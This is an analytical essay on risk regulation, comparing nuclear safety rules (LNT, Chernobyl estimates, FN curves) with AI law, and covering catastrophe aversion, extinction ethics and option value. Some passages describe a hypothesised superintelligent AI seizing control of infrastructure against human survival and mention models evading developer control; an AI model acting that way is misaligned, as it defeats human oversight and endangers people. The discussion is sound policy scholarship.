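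Gronlund calls the figure of 4,000 misleading because it leaves out everyone with a smaller dose, and anyone who accepts LNT has to agree. But the ICRP warns against adding up trivial doses, and the average European received only 0.5 mSv from Chernobyl in twenty years, against about 20 mSv from natural sources. If doses below 10 mSv did no harm, most of the predicted deaths outside the contaminated areas would disappear from the estimate. Still, a person who refuses to add up tiny doses should say that the total is unknown rather than give it as 4,000, which was only ever a partial count.

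Counting cancers will not settle the matter, because the predicted deaths are spread among several hundred million cancers from other causes. Thyroid cancer is the exception. Young children in the Gomel region of Belarus received an average thyroid dose of 630 mSv, mostly from radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed about 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who were under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in Belarus, Ukraine or the contaminated parts of Russia, and 15 of these cancers had been fatal. Radiation caused a substantial fraction of the 6,000.

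Chernobyl was a single disaster, but most of its predicted deaths are a diffuse harm. The accident exposed everyone together, but each person then faced a small and largely separate risk of cancer. Critics of LNT can therefore apply their argument to accident policy, but only to a limited extent.

LNT affects the estimated value of preventing an accident. Suppose a safety improvement removes a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident with the same collective dose as Chernobyl gave Europe, about 28.5 million person-rem. At the agency's $5,200 per person-rem, the avoided dose is worth about $148,000 a year. Counting only the dose to the 600,000 most exposed people reduces that to about $21,000. A plant might therefore install a safety system that costs $100,000 a year under the first calculation but not the second.

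The limits on accident frequency depend much less on LNT. A core damage frequency counts meltdowns, regardless of their effects on health. When the NRC derived its release guidelines from its health objectives, the objective for prompt deaths was the more demanding one. Prompt deaths come from high doses that destroy tissue, and nobody disputes that those doses are dangerous. A regulator convinced that low doses were harmless would still have little reason to let reactors melt down more often. The regulator would also have to consider the loss of land and homes, for which the 1986 policy set no goal.

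### Measured harms from AI

The AI harms that researchers have measured so far are mostly diffuse. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy errors in 20%. The assistants have changed since then, and an error doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Most people who read a wrong answer lose little, but small losses across hundreds of millions of users can add up to a large one.

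Lost work is a more tangible harm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, so a general slowdown is less likely to explain the result. The study was not a randomized experiment, however, so part of the decline may have another cause.

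The hardest step is estimating harm from exposure. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use the chatbot in a given week show explicit signs of planning or considering suicide. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is 1.2 million people. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse, how many it helped, or how many would have been in the same state without it. AI has no common unit of exposure and no accepted estimate of how harm rises with exposure, so anyone who calls these harms trivial or enormous is guessing.

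AI's everyday harms are also less independent of one another than radiation deaths, which makes their total harder to predict. Millions of people use copies of the same AI model, so a flaw in the model reaches all of them. The total harm can jump after a single bad update, but it can also fall quickly because the developer can correct every copy at once.

### When small harms combine

A more serious challenge to the contrast is that small AI harms could build up into a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

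On the familiar, decisive route, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. It pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and gains control of computers, factories and power grids, becoming harder to stop with each gain. On the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage. Together they weaken the institutions that normally absorb shocks, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

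Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to agree on facts, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has reduced trust in government. Criminals can launch attacks from a large number of badly secured household devices. None of these problems threatens human survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information refuse to cooperate with the recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

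The important assumption is that the harms interact. A simple calculation, which is not hers, shows how much depends on it. Suppose each disruption sets off, on average, *r* further disruptions of the same size. One initial disruption then leads to this total:

**1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1**

If *r* is 0.2, the total is 1.25, so the knock-on effects add little. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in practice the cascade continues until something outside the model stops it or little is left to disrupt.

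Precaution is also worth more in the fragile society. Lowering *r* by 0.1 in the sturdy society, from 0.2 to 0.1, prevents about 0.14 disruptions for each initial one. The same reduction in the fragile society, from 0.9 to 0.8, prevents 5. If AI's harms interact as Kasirzadeh suggests, regulators could not give them a fixed monetary value like that of a person-rem, because a harm does more damage when society is already fragile.

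One of the two objections she considers is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, so the collapse of this one might not either. She replies that today's societies are far more interconnected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The example supports her claim that shocks spread, but it is weaker evidence that societies cannot recover, since most economies and supply chains did.

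The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts the complexity but sees it as a reason to build monitoring systems and computer simulations. Until someone builds them, her hypothesis has no estimated value of *r*, no agreed warning sign and no known threshold. She establishes that small harms could lead to a catastrophe but not how likely that is, and the 2040 scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached.

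She recommends a different policy for each route. For the decisive route, she favours central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For the accumulative route, she wants regulators in different sectors to share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

### How AI law separates the two kinds of risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already makes a similar distinction, with one set of duties for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

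The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. Its list includes software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit, marks exams or helps the police assess evidence. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties mostly address diffuse harms, such as the rejection of qualified applicants, one at a time, by a biased tool.

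Systemic risk depends on what a model can do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The division is not exact. Systems that help run power and water supplies count as high-risk, although their failure could hurt many people at once. The definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so it could cover some of the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

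In 2026 the EU postponed most of its duties for high-risk AI, which are aimed mainly at diffuse harm, but not its duties for models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties had been due in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed duties will still take effect, and the delay does not mean that legislators found them wasteful.

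California confines its main law on advanced AI to catastrophes. Senate Bill 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, gives the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

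- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

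The words "single incident" exclude diffuse harm, however large. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million users gave advice that killed one user in 100,000 each year. None of the resulting 8,000 deaths a year would count under the definition, although an accident that injured 51 people could. The definition would also exclude most of the accumulative route, because it would cover the cyberattack that triggered the collapse but not the years of damage that made the collapse possible.

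The California law sets thresholds for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Nuclear regulators specify that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Large AI developers in California must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. These requirements are much less burdensome than designing a reactor to meet a numerical target, and they let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

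### Which AI rules the radiation critique can reach

The critique of ALARA applies best to rules like the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. A hiring tool can wrong many people, but each wrong is limited, and regulators can usually detect the pattern and correct it. Critics can fairly ask what such a rule costs, how much harm it prevents and where compliance should stop. A company that spends millions documenting a tool with a negligible error rate resembles a nuclear plant that pays $20,000 to avoid one person-rem of exposure. But critics would still have to estimate the costs and the harm prevented, which few people have done for AI.

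Even here, the critique would have less force if the harms interacted. If AI-written falsehoods make a society less able to handle its next crisis, a rule against them has benefits beyond the direct harm it prevents. But advocates could claim this hidden benefit for almost any regulation, so they should have to show how one harm makes another worse. Without that evidence, it is reasonable to judge a rule by the direct harm it prevents.

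The argument from small doses does not apply to the EU's systemic-risk duties or California's definition of catastrophic risk. Those rules concern events that could kill many people at once, for which nobody has shown an upper limit. The right nuclear comparison is with the rules on meltdowns, which would still be justified if LNT turned out to be wrong.

The complaint about a missing stopping point does apply to AI, but the nuclear rules show that a duty to reduce catastrophic risk can have one. Gordon and colleagues report that British regulators use two thresholds for accidents that could kill 100 people. The yearly risk from a new site should be below 1 in 100,000, and once it is below 1 in 10 million, regulators will generally not seek further improvement. An AI regulator could copy that structure, but only with a credible way to estimate how often such accidents would happen. Until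 then, companies and regulators will have to argue over when a precaution is sufficient without a number to settle it.

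## Whether deaths that come together deserve more caution

Even a regulator who knew the chance of an AI disaster would have to decide how much to spend on preventing it. That depends partly on whether a death counts for more when many other people die in the same event. Real catastrophes make this hard to judge because they are often irreversible and hard to predict as well as large. Two hypothetical cases avoid these complications, because in both everyone knows the exact risk and the rest of the world eventually recovers.

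- **Case A:** ten million people each face a separate 1-in-100,000 risk of death.
- **Case B:** there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that all ten million die together.

Each person runs the same risk in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is 100 in both. The cases differ in their standard deviation, which measures how far the death toll typically strays from its average:

**Case A: √(10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.99999) ≈ 10**

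**Case B: 10,000,000 × √(0.00001 × 0.99999) ≈ 31,600**

The toll will nearly always fall between 70 and 130 in case A, and will almost certainly be zero in case B. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call people catastrophe averse if they prefer the less spread-out of two tolls with the same average, which here means case A. People who prefer case B are catastrophe accepting, and those with no preference are neutral.

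### The argument for equal spending

Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral about whether deaths come together. Analysts multiply the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, so at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure of $9 million, removing either risk is worth $900 million.

There is also a moral argument for neutrality. Suppose a government pays up to $18 million per expected death to prevent shared disasters, but only $9 million to prevent separate deaths. By moving $18 million from disasters to separate risks, it could save two lives on average instead of one. Anyone who favors the higher price has to explain what benefit, other than saving lives, justifies it.

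The consultancy NERA (2009) sees no good reason for institutions to depart from risk neutrality unless a risk is "systematic", which in finance means that it hits the whole economy at once and nobody can spread it. A government can usually offset a bad result in one project with good results in others. Ten million simultaneous deaths might well fall under NERA's exception, because they would disrupt the economy that those other projects depend on.

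People sometimes even have reason to prefer living or dying together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different aircraft, one will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all surviving and a one-in-four chance of all dying. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. The American president and vice-president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. These examples suggest that the value of separating people's risks depends on what the survivors would suffer and what they could still do.

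### Why one large disaster may do more harm

A hundred deaths from scattered causes don't disrupt a health service, but the sudden loss of ten million people could close hospitals, interrupt food supplies and bankrupt insurers, and some of the survivors would die as a result. If five million survivors died this way, the expected toll in case B would be 150 deaths instead of 100, and even a neutral analyst would spend 50% more on preventing it.

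Recovery also depends on who is left. If the ten million dead were the whole population of a country the size of Portugal, nobody would remain to rebuild its institutions or pass on its culture. Rheinberger and Treich point out that courts would probably not function after a large asteroid strike. Insurance and legal liability normally compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful, but a large enough disaster could destroy both systems.

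The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the argument with larger numbers. He compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, and would prioritize preventing the larger disaster. He thinks losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

All of these are arguments about consequences, and an analyst can in principle add the consequences to the bill. Aversion to disaster as such is a further claim, that large accidents deserve extra weight even after the analyst has counted everything. One way to express it is to treat an accident that kills *N* people as doing *Nᵏ* units of harm. The deaths in case A are separate, so their expected harm is 100 whatever the value of *k*. For case B the result depends heavily on it:

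| *k* | Expected harm in case B | Compared with case A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | the same |
| 1.1 | about 500 | 5 times |
| 1.2 | about 2,500 | 25 times |
| 2 | 1 billion | 10 million times |

A small change in *k* therefore changes the result enormously at this scale, and nobody has a good way of choosing it. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) reject all such formulas. They argue that the number of deaths cannot capture an accident's effect on society, partly because people also treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The meltdown at Three Mile Island fits their view, since it killed nobody at the time but still changed American nuclear regulation.

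A regulator might avoid weights by adopting a rule that puts preventing catastrophe first. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that such rules have problems once they allow any trade-offs. To avoid forbidding every activity with the slightest risk, the regulator has to ignore either small differences in the likelihood of catastrophe or likelihoods below some threshold. Ignoring small differences can make preferences inconsistent, so that the regulator prefers X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z. With a threshold, the regulator has to evaluate all policies together instead of one at a time. Some defenders of the precautionary principle would rather give up the conditions in these proofs than the principle.

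The argument from knock-on damage is easier to defend than a bare aversion to deaths that come together, because critics can check it and because it justifies extra spending only for the extra damage. It gives a regulator a reason to study how well a society would cope with a given disaster before deciding how much more, if anything, to spend on preventing it.

### Frequency–number curves

Some safety regulators express their attitude to large accidents in rules based on a frequency–number (FN) curve, which plots how often accidents at a site would kill at least *n* people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the site's curve should stay below it. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step on either axis multiplies the quantity by ten.

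According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, the line's slope reflects an attitude to large accidents. A slope of −1 is neutral, since accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A slope of −2 reflects aversion to large accidents, since they must be a hundred times rarer.

The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of −2:

**yearly frequency of *n* or more deaths ≤ 0.001 / *n*²**

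Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began with a single point. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the agency has since withdrawn, extended the point into a line with a slope of −1:

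**yearly frequency of *n* or more deaths ≤ 0.01 / *n***

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit, per year | British limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter than the British one for accidents that kill ten people and 10,000 times stricter for those that kill a thousand. But the two limits have different legal effects. Dutch authorities may approve a site that exceeds theirs if they justify the decision. The British limit is the highest risk considered tolerable, and operators below it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

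Neither line was meant for anything like case B. If extended to ten million deaths, the British line would allow an accident of that size once in a billion years, and the Dutch line once in 100 quadrillion years. No engineer could show that a technology met either standard. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed penalising large accidents in another way, by adding three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. If we treat the risks as yearly, case A scores 130 and case B about 95,000. The committee chose the multiplier of three as a policy judgement, so the formula shows how much aversion to large accidents regulators have considered, but it doesn't establish how much is justified.

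Governments have not applied these attitudes consistently. Jongejan (2008) notes in *How safe is safe enough?* that the Dutch industrial criteria give extra weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences count every death equally. The withdrawn British guidance told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because research had cast doubt on explicitly giving large accidents extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich complain that limit lines of this kind have no solid theoretical basis.

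### What people choose in surveys

Most surveys suggest that people accept large accidents more readily than an equal number of scattered deaths. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed, 13 suggested this catastrophe acceptance, three suggested aversion and three were mixed. Regulators have often assumed that the public dreads large accidents more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept the harm from many small accidents more readily than that from rare, severe ones.

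In one study, 222 people were asked about 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that the deaths would be worse in a single accident, while 67% thought they would be worse in separate accidents. In another study, Rheinberger estimated from choices about road safety that *k* was about 0.84. With that value, case B would deserve less than a tenth of the spending on case A, though Rheinberger's participants were considering accidents with only a few deaths.

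The wording of a question can reverse people's answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between two programmes with the same expected number of deaths, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the description emphasised lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain result, but 78% chose the gamble when it emphasised deaths.

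The kind of hazard also seems to matter. A Japanese-led study of electricity generation found aversion to nuclear disasters, and 22 senior French officials showed strong aversion to major accidents. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person in a group of 100, which guarantees exactly one death, or let all 100 face separate 1% risks of death. Of 118 participants, 100 accepted the sacrifice. But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks.

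These surveys are a weak guide to policy on catastrophes because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Psychologists have also found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the toll rises, which may explain some of the acceptance without justifying it. Still, the results undermine the claim that regulators must penalise large accidents because the public demands it.

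### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Fairness may explain some of these answers. One survey asked 53 participants how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to half the islanders would leave that half with a 5% risk and the others with 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3.00, so the participants were probably reacting to the unfairness of leaving half the islanders untreated.

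The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that if people's risks are independent, anyone who prefers to share risk equally must also prefer a more variable death toll, and so cannot be catastrophe averse.

For example, suppose one person faces a 20% risk of death and another faces none, and a regulator can change the risk to 10% each. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way.

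| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears the whole 20% risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each bears a separate 10% risk | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| They draw lots, and the loser bears the 20% risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| They share a single 10% risk | 90% | 0% | 10% |

When two people face separate, equal risks, there is a 1% chance that both die, where before there was none. This chance is the product of their individual risks, and for a given total risk, it is largest when the two risks are equal.

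The other two arrangements show how much the chance of a double death depends on whether the risks are independent. Drawing lots gives each person the same 10% risk beforehand and still rules out a double death. Sharing a single hazard is equally fair but makes a double death ten times as likely as separate risks do. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) show that, for two people, making the risks more equal always makes the toll more catastrophic if the correlation between the risks stays the same or rises. If the correlation falls far enough, the conflict disappears. They give the example of a navigation system that reduces the differences between good and bad drivers, but in which one software bug could make every car crash on the same day. A widely used AI model could have the same two effects.

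Often nobody knows how the risks are linked. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a planner with enough resources to make two of three buildings safe from an earthquake. If the planner fully protects two, exactly one will collapse. If the planner spreads the resources evenly, each building has a one-in-three chance of collapse. The expected number of collapses is still one, but the chance that all three collapse could be anything from zero to one in three, depending on geology the planner may not understand. They prove that in Keeney's model, more equal protection always brings more uncertainty about the total loss.

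Everyone runs the same risk in case A and case B, so fairness between individuals cannot determine which deserves more spending. Keeney's result matters when a regulator decides how to distribute risk. A regulator determined to avoid large accidents may end up concentrating risk on a few people, and ought to justify that to them.

### Extinction as a special case

Case B leaves about eight billion people alive, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Some philosophers think this makes extinction far worse than its death toll suggests. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

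At today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 7.9 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so extinction could prevent almost all of human history from happening. Parfit thought this mattered both to people who value happiness and to those who value achievements in science, art and justice.

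The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average:

**10¹⁶ × 0.00000001 = 100,000,000**

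Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out minds that run on computers and the settlement of other planets. He also applied the argument to existential catastrophes other than extinction.

Counting future generations changes the comparison between risks with equal expected deaths. A 1-in-80-million chance of extinction gives 100 expected deaths among people alive today, the same as cases A and B. Using Bostrom's figure, it also gives an expected loss of 125 million future lives. This argument does not apply to every large disaster. An accident that just met California's legal definition of a catastrophe, with 51 people killed or injured, would have no comparable effect on future generations.

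One objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. On this view, morality is about making people's lives go well, and creating more happy people has no value in itself. Extinction is then terrible because of the people it kills and the plans it cuts short. This view has an awkward consequence that Parfit made famous. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore which children are born. If a policy ruins the climate in 200 years, the people alive then might never have existed without it, so it is hard to explain how it harmed them. Many philosophers think the policy is wrong anyway, which suggests that future people count in some way, but not necessarily that preventing a happy life from starting is as bad as ending one.

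Another objection accepts that future lives matter but doubts that there will be so many. David Thorstad develops it in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose humanity faces the same probability of extinction, *r*, in every century. The expected number of centuries it survives is:

**(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) / *r***

If *r* is 10%, the answer is nine centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to ten, and the gain is one century whatever the value of *r*. With a billion people alive at a time, that is a billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Bostrom's much larger number is right only if the risk falls almost to zero and stays there. Some of its defenders expect this to happen once humanity has passed through an unusually dangerous period, but that forecast needs its own evidence.

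Economists often discount future benefits, which has a similar effect. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives count for about as much as a billion lives today. Parfit and many other philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they are distant in time. Discounting for the chance that future people will never exist is easier to defend, and amounts to Thorstad's objection.

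Critics also worry that such large numbers could justify almost anything. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation, but nobody could tell whether the true chance was one in a trillion or zero. A government that relied on this calculation might neglect people in obvious need in favor of such projects. Yet ignoring every small probability is also hard to defend, since many ordinary safety rules guard against unlikely harms.

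The case for preventing extinction does not depend entirely on future generations. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the people alive today, worth $72 billion at $9 million each. Richard Posner, an American judge, made a similar calculation for the year 2100. He assumed a population of 12 billion and raised the value of a life to $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction. He valued preventing an otherwise certain extinction at $336 quadrillion, without counting anyone born later.

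## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Extinction is irreversible. So are many smaller losses, in the sense that nobody can undo them later at an acceptable cost. A cleared ancient forest, for example, will not grow back within a lifetime. Irreversibility can justify caution even for a regulator who counts every death equally and has no special aversion to large disasters, because by making an irreversible decision the regulator gives up the chance to use what people learn later.

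### The option to decide later

Economists set out this argument in two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both objected to a common shortcut in cost-benefit analysis, treating an uncertain future as if it were certain. Henry considered a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk. Such planners overlook quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

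A hypothetical technology shows how this works. If it is safe, building it earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case building it still earns 10 in the first period but causes an irreversible loss of 120 in the second. Nobody knows at the start whether it is safe. Researchers will find out by the start of the second period, but that is too late to prevent the loss if society has already built it.

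- **Build now:** 10 + (90% × 10) − (10% × 120) = 10 + 9 − 12 = 7
- **Never build:** 0
- **Wait, then build only if the technology is safe:** 90% × 10 = 9

An analyst who treats the decision as now or never compares 7 for building with 0 for not building, and builds. Waiting is better, because it gives up 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 12.

Second-period benefits don't affect that comparison. If a safe technology earned 1,000 in the second period instead of 10, building now and waiting would each be worth 891 more, and waiting would still be ahead by 2. Large later benefits are therefore no reason to hurry, unless delay would shrink or postpone them. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave a similar rule for investors, who should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

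Two different numbers in this example are called option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare waiting with learning, worth 9, and waiting without learning, worth 0. Waiting without learning is worth 0 because building in the second period would be worth 9 − 12 = −3, so society would do better not to build. The difference, 9, is the quasi-option value. An analyst can subtract it as a correction from the 7 for building now, which gives −2, worse than not building. In finance, option value usually means the gain from being free to wait instead of having to choose now or never, which here is 9 − 7 = 2. Quoting the 9 as the advantage of waiting would therefore exaggerate it. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* explains how the two are related.

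### Changing one assumption at a time

The case for waiting in this example is fragile. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 | Wait |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 7 | 0 | Build now |
| People discover the harm after the first period and can stop it at a cost of 10 | 18 | 9 | Build now |
| The chance of harm is 5% | 13.5 | 9.5 | Build now |
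| Research during the wait detects only half of harmful technologies | 7 | 3 | Build now |
| The irreversible loss is 1,200 | −101 | 9 | Wait |

Pausing a technology has quasi-option value only if people learn something from the pause, and that value depends on the quality of their research. If the research never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a real danger, it has to detect more than five in six harmful technologies for waiting to be better than building now.

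The ability to stop the harm matters even more. If the harm can be stopped for 10, building now earns 10 in the first period and 9 on average in the second, minus 1 for the 10% chance of having to pay that 10, for a total of 18. If a failed attempt would leave the full loss of 120, building now is still better than waiting as long as the attempt has more than an 18% chance of success. The required chance rises with the size of the loss, and for a loss of 12,000 it is more than 99%.

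Large losses also change the role of option value. When the loss is 1,200, building now has a lower expected value than never building, so option value matters only to the choice between giving up the technology and keeping the option to build it later. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough can oppose building now without a theory of irreversibility, but needs one to explain why a temporary pause is better than a permanent ban.

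### Sunstein's principle and two meanings of "irreversible"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the economists' argument into a rule for regulators, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle (*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, 2008). Under this rule, regulators who face an irreversible loss of uncertain timing, size or likelihood should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open. Sunstein admits that he has no formula for the size of the premium. He has a separate principle for catastrophes.

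The principle needs a narrower definition of "irreversible" than the everyday one. Time runs in one direction, so a person who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it does not call for special precautions. Sunstein finds two more useful meanings:

- **Lost flexibility.** A decision is irreversible if it closes off choices that people may want once they know more. Sunstein applies this meaning to climate change, since greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and early cuts make it cheaper to limit warming later.
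- **Loss of something unique.** A loss is irreversible if nothing could replace what has gone. Sunstein's main example is the extinction of a species. People do trade such things against money, but a cheque does not bring back the tiger.

A loss can be irreversible in one of these senses but not the other. A company that builds a factory in the wrong place loses flexibility, though the factory is hardly unique. If everyone knew for certain that a dam would wipe out a species of fish, they would have nothing to learn by waiting, so waiting would have no option value, but the loss would still be irreversible in the sense of uniqueness. Regulators can't use that second sense to work out how much to spend, but Sunstein thinks it helps people see why they should not dismiss some losses as mere costs.

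A decision can also become hard to reverse for political or psychological reasons. American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before committing to them. In a 1989 case, Judge Stephen Breyer argued that courts may need to halt a project if the agency has skipped this study, because administrators are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have barely started. By the time the study is done, the agency may no longer have a real choice, even though it could still tear the project down.

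But courts recognize that stopping an activity can also do irreversible harm. Some federal courts used to presume that any environmental violation did irreparable damage and so usually justified an order to stop. They allowed an exception where the order itself would do irreparable harm. If loggers need a road to remove diseased trees, for instance, closing it could let the infection spread through the forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

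### When precaution is irreversible too

Sunstein raises a more general form of this objection. Money spent on precautions usually can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be trivial. The benefits people miss while they wait are also lost for good. In the two-period example, the 10 from the first period never comes back, even if the technology proves safe.

Small added drawbacks to waiting can change the result of that example. If waiting requires 3 of unrecoverable spending on research and controls, it is worth 6, and building now, worth 7, is better. Even without that spending, building now is better if there is more than a two-in-nine chance that officials will keep a temporary restriction after researchers have shown the technology to be safe. Breyer's point about unfinished projects also applies to restrictions, since agencies and companies can become attached to rules they have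 already paid for.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that the sunk cost of a regulation is a reason to delay it, while the permanent damage it would prevent is a reason to adopt it now. In his model, a pollutant builds up, the social cost of each unit changes unpredictably, and the government can make one permanent cut in emissions at a sunk cost. With a discount rate of 4%, and a social cost that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year, Pindyck's formula implies that the government should wait until the cut's expected benefit is twice its cost, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the cut as soon as the two were equal. If the fluctuations are only 10%, the benefit must be about 1.4 times the cost.

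The doubling is not a general rule for dangerous technologies, because Pindyck's model assumes that the government always knows the current cost of pollution and can act when that cost rises. In the model, no sudden disaster strikes before the government can respond. The calculation is better suited to a regulator deciding whether to require expensive equipment against a slowly changing harm than to one trying to prevent a single irreversible event.

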